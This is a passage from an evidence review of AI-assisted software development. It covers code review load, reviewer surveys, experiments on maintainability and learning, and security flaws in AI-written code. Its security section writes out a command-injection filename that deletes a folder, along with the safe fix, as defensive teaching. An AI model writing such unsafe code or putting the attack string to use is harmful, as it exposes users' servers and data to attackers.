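Firms may also have changed their rules. Woodruff mentions an engineer, one of 21 people interviewed for the study, whose company had outages caused by AI-generated commits and then required a senior person to approve all AI-generated code. Such a rule slows approval even if drafts are as good as before. The delay is still a consequence of using AI, but adding reviewers who aren't senior wouldn't remove it.

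### Is review overloaded, or is it working?

Two days before his article on the study, Woodruff published an essay arguing that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without reading it. He withdrew that claim after seeing the November results, and now describes review as a safeguard that works under a heavy load. Reviewers receive more drafts, many of them worse, and send them back, and the number of bug reports per developer has not changed significantly.

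The result on bug reports is surprising because the number of changes rose by 35.7 percent. The number of faults that reach users can stay the same only if the average change causes about 26 percent fewer of them. According to Chen and Stratton's model, drafts have also become worse, so the checks would have to make up for that too.

Reviewers may have improved that much, since they comment more and ask for more revisions. But their labor rose only about 6 percent per pull request and hardly changed per line of code. These figures are rough because they are ratios of separate estimates. They suggest that reviewers haven't stopped reading, but give little sign that they are studying each change much more closely. A pull request probably sits idle for most of the extra time it spends in review.

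The bug count could have stayed flat even if code quality fell. A programmer with an agent may fix a small bug in minutes without filing a report. Some of the new code may be internal tools and tests, where faults don't affect customers. Design faults can appear after the period the records cover, and an effect that is not statistically significant may still be greater than zero. Woodruff adds that the study contains no data on outages, and that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

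Earlier records from another analytics company, Faros AI, are less reassuring about totals. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites Faros figures from June 2025 that show 98 percent more merged pull requests, 91 percent longer review times and 9 percent more bugs. Faros sells products for measuring engineering work, so it benefits when managers worry about AI's effect on their teams. Its figures can also be read favorably. If merged changes nearly doubled and bugs rose by 9 percent, there were about 45 percent fewer bugs per merged change, though users would still have met more bugs in total.

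Delivery stability, meaning how rarely a release fails or needs urgent repair, is a closer measure of outages. DORA, a Google research program, surveys software teams about it every year. *The bottleneck AI coding assistants moved rather than removed* cites DORA's 2024 estimate that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption went with 7.2 percent lower stability and 1.5 percent lower throughput. The estimate is a correlation between survey answers from before coding agents were common. The same article reports that about 40 percent of teams in DORA's research combine high speed with high stability, so teams don't have to give up one for the other.

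Reviewers can be overloaded and still effective. A reviewer who used to stop 12 faults a month and now stops 18 is doing more good, even if two more get past and the work leaves no time for anything else. Records of delays, comments and bug tickets can't show how long that reviewer will keep reading carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) suggests that this care could fade, reporting rising approval and declining scrutiny in people's review of agents' code.

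### What reviewers at one large company say

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company, evidently Microsoft, where three of the four authors work. Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot, so it has a commercial interest in the answers. The survey ran from late July to late August 2026, and the typical respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews.

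Respondents who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding compared their experience then and now. The table shows the share who said each item happened more or less often than before. The rest reported no change.

| Reviewers' experience | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
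| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The author's revision didn't address the comments | 24% | 31% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The third row is the best evidence against the view that review is working, because reviewers should know whether they read as carefully as they wanted to, even if they can't know what they missed. The last two rows count in AI's favor. Descriptions have improved, probably because it is easy to have a model write a long one, and authors respond to comments at least as well as they did before.

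A good description can't replace an author who understands the change. One interviewee asked authors why they had written something a certain way, and they said the AI had done it and they had left it like that. Another used to review trusted colleagues' code less strictly, but now reviews every pull request as strictly as an intern's because he can't tell how much of it the colleague has examined. This loss of trust would lengthen reviews even if AI-written code were no worse than human-written code.

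The complaint about size seems to conflict with Chen and Stratton's figures, which imply that the average pull request grew by only about 6 percent. Reviewers may be noticing how many large changes they get rather than the average size. If one change in ten is too large and a reviewer's load rises from 20 to 27 a month, the reviewer gets 2.7 oversized changes a month instead of 2. A few enormous changes can also take up much of a reviewer's week without raising the firm's average much. The company may also differ from the 655 firms. Separately, Jellyfish found that AI-assisted pull requests contain 18 percent more code on average.

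The interviews and the survey disagree on some points. Interviewees complained that code authors ignored comments, repeated mistakes and wasted reviewers' time, but survey respondents said all three had become less common. Newman and colleagues had chosen most interviewees for their very heavy review loads, and some worked with old code whose local conventions AI tools often miss. The average respondent may therefore be coping while the busiest reviewers are not. Since most reviews go to people who already know the code, a company's review capacity could depend heavily on those busiest reviewers.

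Reviewers' work is changing as well as growing. About 71 percent of respondents agreed that their reviews had shifted toward design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. The shift is partly welcome because automated tools now catch many small errors before a person looks. But reviewers also said that code authors discuss designs with them less in advance, so reviewers may first see a design after the code is finished. Rejecting it then is awkward, though it wastes less work than it used to if an agent can write the replacement in an hour.

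Review has also helped people learn a system. Sixty-two percent of respondents agreed that reviews felt less like a chance to mentor the author, while 19 percent disagreed, and one interviewee described himself as passing comments through to a language model. Respondents were split on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the codebase, with 43 percent agreeing and 38 percent disagreeing. This may be the survey's most important question for oversight, and the responses show no clear decline in that value. One developer who had built his own review agent was reluctant to let it run without him because reviewing was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

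Respondents who had used AI to review code had slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who had not. This is probably because people with too many reviews turn to AI for help, though Newman and colleagues point out that the correlation doesn't establish the cause. Among those who had used AI, 78 percent said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent said it had made them faster. A reviewer can finish each change sooner and still face a growing backlog, particularly if colleagues' agents are also getting faster.

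In a survey by Newman and colleagues, more respondents favored having authors check their own changes than adding reviewers. About 41 percent had seen teams expect authors to review their changes before submitting them, and 27 percent of respondents put this among the two most helpful practices. Only 31 percent had seen teams assign more people or hours to review, and 11 percent put that among the top two. These are opinions, and nobody measured whether faults fell. They fit the explanation that poor drafts cause much of the delay, because an author's check removes a round of review, while an extra reviewer only shortens the wait.

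### A sponsored survey, and the limits of asking people

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has a commercial interest in this result. But the result agrees with Chen and Stratton's records and with the Microsoft survey, where 56 percent said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22 percent said it had become easier.

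Some of the other answers are less favorable to a company that sells automated review. Only 14 percent said their organization had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Forty-seven percent said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote.

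"Rely on" could mean that an agent checks its own work before a colleague reads it, which is the practice Microsoft's reviewers rated most helpful. It could also mean that no one but the agent reads the work, which removes the only independent check. In Chen and Stratton's data, 79.1 percent of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. The first meaning is therefore more likely for the typical firm, though we can't infer from this what the exceptions do.

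Both surveys depend on who chose to answer. Newman and colleagues wrote to 28,130 people and received usable responses from 9 percent of them. Developers overloaded with reviews might have been more likely to answer because they wanted to complain, or less likely because they had no time. With a response rate that low, the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gaps between "more" and "less" answers.

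Respondents also had to compare their current work with their memory of work before AI-assisted coding, which for many was several years earlier. Developers misjudge more recent work too. Dubach describes an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, in which developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Today's agents are far better, so they may no longer slow developers down, but there is little reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed. The 68 percent who told Newman and colleagues that AI speeds up their reviews may be right, but their answers can't establish that it does.

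Self-reports can't measure how many faults reviewers miss, because reviewers can't report faults they didn't notice. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but introduced another fault that affected how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after the change was in the codebase. Until then, everyone involved would have said in a survey that the review had gone well. Sonar's respondents face a similar difficulty when they estimate how much of their code comes from AI.

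### Two forecasts for 2031

At the end of the November version, Chen and Stratton simulate the next five years. If coding gets faster but review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031, or about 10 percent a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4 percent, or about 35 percent a year.

Output levels off in the slow scenario because code and review can't easily replace each other. Demirer and colleagues put a number on this. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. Economists commonly use a formula that, with this elasticity and equal weights for the two, becomes

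output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

where A is the work that AI does and H is the work that people do, both starting at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. If A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26 percent. The equal weights are just for illustration, and the whole calculation assumes that the human tasks stay human. An AI reviewer that a firm could trust would move work from H to A, and the limit would rise.

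The two scenarios are better read as estimates of how much is lost to slow review than as predictions. Nobody knows how fast review will improve, and agents are changing so quickly that five years is a long way to forecast. Both scenarios also depend on faster review being as good as slower review, which is in doubt.

Woodruff worries about what managers will do with the larger number. A company can speed up approval with smaller changes, better tests and tools that help people understand a change. It can also let a model approve another model's work, or set a target for approval time that reviewers then meet. All of these reduce time to approval, so a manager who looks only at that figure can't tell which one caused the drop. Newman and colleagues mention a mid-sized company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of reviews grew just as fast, and AI review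 largely replaced human review.

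## Controlled experiments on maintaining and understanding AI-assisted code

In Harding's data, regular AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users, but most of that gap existed before AI could have caused it. Randomized experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who works with AI. Skilled or hurried programmers are then about equally likely to end up in either group, so a large difference at the end probably comes from the tool. Such experiments are expensive, so most use small tasks and few people.

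### Changing a stranger's code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for someone else to change. In the first phase, developers added a cooking-time option to the recipe search in RecipeFinder, a small Java web application with about 2,500 lines of mediocre code. Developers who worked with AI produced 39 solutions, and those who worked without it produced 37.

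In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended the search to cover cost. They didn't know the previous author and worked without AI. About 95 percent of the 151 participants in both phases were professional developers.

| Second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to make the change | 136 min | 173 min | −37 min (−90 to +38) |
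| Mean CodeHealth afterwards (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median share of lines that tests run | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Mean self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.1 (−0.4 to +0.1) |

CodeHealth is a score that falls as a program accumulates code smells. It is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works.

None of the four differences is large enough to rule out chance. The interval for time runs from 52 percent faster to 22 percent slower than the median for code written without AI. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). The AI-assisted code was therefore probably not drastically harder to change, but it may have been moderately harder.

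The times are also imprecise. Almost half the participants took breaks, so Borg and colleagues asked them to estimate how long they had worked. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If tangled code had made people quit, the results from those who finished would make that code look easier to work with than it was. Dropout probably didn't distort the comparison much, because each first-phase solution went to about three people, and similar shares of the two groups finished.

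A more basic limit is that only the second phase was randomized. In the first, developers who liked AI used it and the others didn't, so the experiment compares code by people who like AI with code by everyone else. The AI group included more Java beginners, which might have made its code worse. A second analysis adjusted for this and for how habitually people used AI. It found that when a habitual user had written the original code with AI, CodeHealth after the second phase was slightly higher, by 0.10 points (95 percent credible interval 0.02 to 0.19). There was a larger difference, 0.16 points, in favor of code first written by advanced Java developers rather than beginners.

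However, 55 percent of developers who inherited AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse, compared with 31 percent of the others. But 20 percent removed such a function's complexity altogether, compared with 9 percent of the others. Borg and colleagues compared many kinds of code smell in two small groups, so some differences of this size are likely due to chance.

Every developer in Borg's experiment had to add the same feature. A team with Cursor can add more features, and the experiment couldn't detect the extra complexity and warnings that come with that growth. This may explain why its results seem to conflict with the rise in complexity that He and colleagues found in projects that adopted Cursor.

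The experiment can still show whether people write more code than the task needs. In the first phase, the median AI user added 123 lines and the median developer without AI added 166. The largest solution without AI had 660 new lines, while four AI users added more than 2,000 each. One of them added 10,788 lines, about 90 percent of which were comments, tests and a library for styling web pages. That solution had the second-highest CodeHealth of its phase, so code can have a good average score and still contain a lot of extra material for the next person to look through.

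Borg and colleagues passed only solutions that met the acceptance tests to the second phase, so no one there had to work with AI code that plainly failed. They collected the data between October 2024 and January 2025, when most of the AI users had GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT and a person still assembled the solution. The result may not apply to changes that an agent wrote alone.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

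A programmer can deliver readable code without learning much from writing it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured that learning directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells coding agents, so the unfavorable result goes against the company's commercial interest.

In one experiment, 52 programmers worked on two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. They had to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and then retrieve records and handle the missing ones. Half the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they understood Trio's concepts, could read code that used it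 and could diagnose errors.

Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without it. The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, which is not a statistically significant difference. But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time before completing the second task, while everyone with AI finished, so the measured times understate the AI group's speed advantage.

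The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin explain that people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them, which taught them what goes wrong in Trio and why. They hadn't planned to compare question types, and the quiz had a few questions of each type, but their explanation is convincing.

Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

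| What they did | People | Mean time | Mean quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let AI take over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

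Half of these people averaged about 33 percent and the other half about 69 percent, slightly above the average without AI. Nobody assigned the six approaches at random, so these averages don't establish that AI does no harm if people ask enough questions. Curious people may ask more questions and also learn more with any tool. The group without AI included both curious and incurious people, so comparing its average with that of the best AI users favors the AI users. The 86 percent figure also comes from only two people.

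The people who asked AI to debug for them were the slowest and scored the lowest. This result is worth testing properly because people often hand error messages back to the AI repeatedly, which can be mistaken for careful work.

Participants had reason to hurry because Shen and Tamkin told them to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. A programmer who expects to maintain the code for years has more reason to understand it. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people can delegate without composing a careful question. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

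### Finding faults in a proposed change

Reviewers have to notice mistakes in code that looks finished, which neither experiment tested directly. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closest, but they are most relevant to the author's own check before submission, which Microsoft's reviewers rated among the most helpful practices. If authors learn least about diagnosing errors when AI writes their code, that check may be weakest at finding errors, which is what the team most relies on it to do.

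Researchers could test oversight directly by planting known faults in proposed changes and counting how many of them reviewers find. One fault could be the `>` that should be `>=` in the online shop's delivery fee code. Researchers could show the same change to two groups of reviewers and tell only one group that an AI wrote it. Any difference in the faults the groups found would come from the label. To learn whether AI's mistakes are harder to spot, researchers would also need to compare AI-written and human-written changes of similar size and difficulty, all with the same label.

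These effects could work in opposite directions, since a label might make reviewers more suspicious while tidy AI code might still hide a wrong condition better than clumsy human code does. Alenezi assumed in a simulation that it does, but neither Borg's results nor Shen and Tamkin's can confirm or refute that.

### Measured speed and felt speed

How much time a team sets aside for checking depends partly on how much time it thinks AI saves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports METR's first trial, compared developers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed with the measured effect. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly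 used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it, took 119, and afterwards believed they had taken 80.

Other trials had found large gains. Borg and colleagues cite two. In one, by Peng and colleagues, freelancers with Copilot built a web server 55.8 percent faster. In the other, at Google, developers with AI were 21 percent faster, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for skill and familiarity with the task. Cui and colleagues, in trials with 4,867 developers at three companies, found that those with Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks a week. The tasks and settings differed too much for a single average across the trials to be meaningful. An assistant can save a newcomer hours of reading documentation,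 but may give little new information to someone who has worked on the same project for five years.

METR's slowdown finding is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported results from a second trial that began in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks by 57 developers. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial.

| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
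|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In both later estimates, AI saves time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger, because developers withheld the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, in case the task was randomly assigned to be done without AI. Other developers refused to join. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

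A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers withhold the tasks where it would help most. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5 percent of the time on seven of them and 60 percent on the other three. The overall saving would be 21.5 percent, but if the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will measure a saving of 5 percent.

Time also became harder to measure as developers began to use agents. Some did other work while an agent ran and couldn't say how long the original task had taken. Some also reported that the quality of the code, or the amount of tests and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI. The time estimates don't measure these differences, so a faster task may have left more or less for others to check.

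Self-reports since then have been far more optimistic. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, they put the increase at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The difference makes sense if people use AI to build things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as a dashboard. It also resembles Chen and Stratton's finding that code increased more than finished work did.

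METR treats even the lower figures with caution. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded. Its own employees, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

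A newer design compares AI models with each other, so no one has to work without AI. METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

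That is strong evidence of progress between models, though it can't show how much either model helps compared with using none. Success on this task is also unusually easy to measure, because anyone can time the finished program. The running time doesn't indicate how easily a colleague could understand or modify the code.

So AI probably speeds up most programmers now, including many whom it slowed down in early 2025. Kinniment and colleagues describe rapidly improving models whose abilities are getting harder to measure, and their effect on people is getting harder to measure too. Even in the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's one-hour experiment, 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

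### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between the code a team depends on and the code somebody on the team understands. Osmani uses the term for much the same problem Storey calls cognitive debt. If agents build a system and reviewers check only the changed lines, tests may pass for months before the team discovers that nobody knows why the system works as it does.

In the online shop, a programmer who wrote the delivery rule by hand would probably have wondered about vouchers and remembered the answer. If an agent chose to apply the 50 euros before the discount without mentioning it, the programmer may not know that a choice was made. Someone changing the voucher system a year later must then work out whether it was deliberate.

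This becomes a serious debt only if people learn less when AI writes the code, don't catch up later, and have no colleague who knows what they missed. The missing knowledge must also make later changes slower or more dangerous.

Researchers have mainly tested whether individuals learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin found that they do, at least in the short run, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across controlled learning experiments. AI can improve immediate performance while later performance without it stays flat or gets worse, depending on how people interact with the tool. But Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge of a library, which is different from knowledge of a system. Their participants had no customers, old design decisions or colleagues' code to keep track of.

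Borg and colleagues measured the effort that later changes took and found no clear difference between AI-assisted code and other code. In both groups, a stranger made the changes and couldn't ask the original developer anything. The result suggests that AI-assisted code is about as readable to an outsider as other code. It doesn't refute the idea of comprehension debt, in which a team loses the original developer's understanding, because the study didn't test whether a developer who used AI would have been less able to explain or repair the code.

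The debt may also stay small. If programmers can ask an agent to explain a module when they need to, the team may not have to keep all that knowledge in its members' heads. Eight of Borg's first-phase participants said AI had helped them learn unfamiliar technology or find their way around the project. Asking an agent works better for learning what the code does than why someone wanted it that way, unless the reason is written down. The programmer also has to be able to tell when the explanation is wrong.

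Researchers don't yet know whether whole teams lose their understanding of their code over months or years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that experiments can measure learning but are too small to show what happens across the workforce, and that records of AI use cover many people without measuring what they learn. Chen and Stratton's data, for example, show how long a review took, but not whether the reviewer could explain the code afterwards. Newman and colleagues asked reviewers about this and got divided answers.

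A better test would follow teams working on their own systems for several months, then ask them to predict what a change would break or to fix a planted bug. METR's experience shows that few teams would agree to work without AI for that long, but they might agree to use it differently. Half the teams, chosen at random, could require developers to explain each AI-written change in their own words before merging it, while the others worked as usual. This would also show whether asking questions helped Shen and Tamkin's best scorers, or whether the kind of people who ask questions would have done well anyway.

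## Security flaws in AI-written code

A developer who explains a change before merging it will usually describe what it does for an ordinary user. Security depends on what the code does when an attacker chooses the input. An error that affects one order in a million may never cause problems for a shop's customers, but an attacker who knows about it can place that order repeatedly.

### How working code can be open to attack

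Suppose the online shop prints customers' photos on mugs and compresses each uploaded photo to save space. An AI writes this line, where `name` is the file name that the customer chose:

```python
subprocess.run("gzip " + name, shell=True)
```

The line builds a text command and sends it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands on a server. For a photo named `cat.jpg`, the shell runs `gzip cat.jpg` and the test passes. But the shell treats whatever follows a semicolon as a new command. In an attack called command injection, someone could upload a photo named `cat.jpg; rm -r orders`, and the server would compress one photo and then delete the folder of orders.

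The safe version passes the program and its arguments as separate items in a list:

```python
subprocess.run(["gzip", "--", name])
```

No shell reads the name now, so gzip looks for a file with an odd name. The two hyphens stop gzip from treating a name that begins with a hyphen as an option.

Both versions do the same thing with `cat.jpg`. A test with a space in the file name would expose the unsafe one by chance, because the shell would read the name as two files. Otherwise, someone has to think about what the program must never do, which the request to "compress the photos" doesn't specify. Liu and colleagues found a risky Copilot command of the same form as the unsafe version. A later commit, also written with Copilot's help, replaced it with an argument list.

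### The first studies

Liu and colleagues cite the best-known early result, from a 2021 study by Hammond Pearce and colleagues. Pearce's team had GitHub Copilot complete programs in situations where a mistake would create a vulnerability, and about 40 percent of the resulting programs were vulnerable. Because the study tested only risky situations, this figure does not measure the share of all AI-written code that is unsafe.

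Two user studies then reached different conclusions. In one, by Perry and colleagues, people with an assistant based on an OpenAI Codex model wrote significantly less secure code than people without it, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the AI less and worked harder on their prompts had fewer vulnerabilities in their code. Schneier on Security's *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure* quotes the study's summary of these findings.

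In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students program a shopping list in C. Those with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10 percent higher than those without one.

Much of the disagreement may come from the different tasks the studies set. Perry's participants had to write code that encrypted messages and queried databases, where a plausible answer from an AI can be badly wrong. The other study's task, a shopping list in C, mostly tests careful handling of memory. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and in both a person still decided what code to keep. Perry's finding about confidence may hold up longer than the finding about flaws, since METR's first trial also found that developers misjudged AI's effect on their work.

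### Working code and secure code in 2026

Newer benchmarks give separate scores for code that works and code that is also secure. In one of the broadest, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 vulnerabilities from real software in seven languages. They removed the code around each one and asked agents to write the missing function, files or larger part of the program. The instructions described only what the code should do. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether it withstood an attack on the running program.

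Six agents produced working code for 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1 percent, and the lowest rate was 16.4 percent. A user who accepted all code that passed the functional tests would therefore have accepted a vulnerable program most of the time.

In one task, the agent Kimi K3 rebuilt a component that imports uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks, fixed a problem with corrupt archives and passed all 14 functional tests. But it read the files with a parser's default setting, which lets a crafted file create objects of almost any type inside the program. Attackers can often use this to run their own code. The component failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used the same parser's safe setting and passed.

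The success rate depended heavily on the kind of weakness. The table gives averages over the six agents.

| Weakness | What the code has to do | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory it has reserved | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | Keep an attacker's file name inside the right folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | Stop input from running as a command or query | 23.9% |
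| Access control | Check that this user may do this | 18.3% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to contact addresses that an attacker picks | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Withhold data that this user shouldn't see | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues explain that checks near the top, such as making sure that an index isn't past the end of the list, are part of writing code well, while those at the bottom are policies. For example, whether a support worker may see a customer's home address depends on the business, and an agent can't learn that from the code alone.

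These scores can't show that AI writes less secure code than people do, because the programmers who wrote the original flaws would score zero on this test. Wu and colleagues also favored flaws that were in large projects and had taken changes to many lines to fix, which makes the tasks harder than typical programming work.

Results were much better on an easier set of tasks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 5.5, wrote working code in 94.2 percent of attempts at 48 tasks, and puts the share that was also secure at 86.7 percent. The two tests also used different models, but the choice of tasks probably explains most of the gap between 87 and 25 percent. Some working code was vulnerable in both tests, and neither figure is the security rate of AI-written code in general.

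Asking agents for secure code helps, but not reliably. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code without plausible vulnerabilities, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, and its functional score hardly changed. The agent could evidently have avoided many of the flaws it left in without the reminder. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only about one point from the same sentence. Scores for request forgery and information exposure stayed among the lowest for every agent that got the reminder. In the test of Claude Code, a similar request made more of the code secure but less of it work, so the combined score rose by only 1.2 points.

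### Has security kept pace with function?

Wu and colleagues didn't test older models, so their results don't show a trend. The longest series of results over time comes from Veracode, a company that sells security testing. Veracode gives models coding prompts that don't mention security, then checks the code for four kinds of flaw.

The table combines results from Veracode (2025), Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and *LLMs Are Getting Smarter but Not Safer* (2026), and the October figures that Veracode (2026) announced. The first row comes from Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026).

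| Models | Security tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Average, 2025 study | 55% |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | 70% |
| GPT-5 Mini, October 2025 | 72% |
| Average, spring 2026 | about 55% |
| Average, summer 2026 | 56% |
| Average, October 2026 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, October 2026 | 73% |

The average has started to rise, but the best score rose only from 72 to 73 percent in a year, or about one more task out of the 80 that Veracode used in 2025. In its announcement, Veracode calls 73 percent a record and gives the previous high as 68 percent, but its own figure for GPT-5 Mini is higher than 68.

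In code that people request without mentioning security, function has improved much faster than security. By summer 2026, practically all the code had correct syntax. Correct syntax is a very low bar, but METR's time horizons also grew quickly over the same year.

Even the recent gain came almost entirely from one flaw, log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records. That improvement helps oversight, because investigators rely on those records after an attack. Vonk found that the scores for weak cryptography and SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, stayed flat between July and October, at about 87 and 84 percent. The score for cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a web page to run code in another visitor's browser, rose from 15 to 18 percent.

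Veracode's average also depends on which models and how many tasks of each kind it includes. Veracode sells security testing, so it benefits from low scores, although it did publish the improvement.

### Learning from insecure neighbors

An agent that reads a project before adding to it can copy the project's insecure coding patterns. Pearce and colleagues had already noticed that example functions in the prompt changed how secure Copilot's completions were. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that choose what to read, in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*.

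Researchers took 20 memory-safety flaws from five C and C++ projects, deleted the code around each and asked AI agents to rewrite it. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check. When that code lacked the check, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average across five models. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91 to 42 percent. The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also copied flaws.

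The effect was far smaller in a second experiment, where agents wrote complete web services next to unrelated ones and didn't need the surrounding code. Compared with having no neighbors, insecure neighbors lowered the share of services that were both working and secure by 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbors raised it by 4.4. The 35-point gap came from tasks that Sun and colleagues chose for having similar code elsewhere in the project, and they had found such code for only 253 of 804 candidate flaws. That gap is therefore probably near the upper end of what a team would see.

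When Sun and colleagues gave agents the common instruction to follow the existing structure and style, the harm from insecure neighboring code doubled for the model GLM 5.3, from 4.5 to 9 points. Teams have good reasons to give that instruction, because consistent code is easier to review. Warning agents not to copy bugs led to less harm than the style instruction, but it also made them learn less from secure examples.

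An old flaw in a project is now more harmful because an AI agent may copy it into new code, and repairing the flaw helps prevent those copies. For example, if an online shop's oldest upload function passes file names to the shell, an agent may well use that function as the template for the next three.

### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI

Benchmarks use chosen tasks, so researchers at Georgia Tech have tried to count the flaws that AI helped introduce into published software. Their tracker, Vibe Security Radar, collects public security advisories and looks for the commit that repaired each flaw. It traces the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them and searches that commit for marks left by 40 AI tools. It then uses a language model to assess whether the marked commit caused the flaw or only changed the same file.

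By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had found 78 AI-linked vulnerabilities among 46,831 advisories, 43 of them critical or high in severity. The tracker had a fix to work from for only 24 percent of the advisories, or about 11,200, so the 78 are better measured as 0.7 percent of those than as 0.17 percent of the total.

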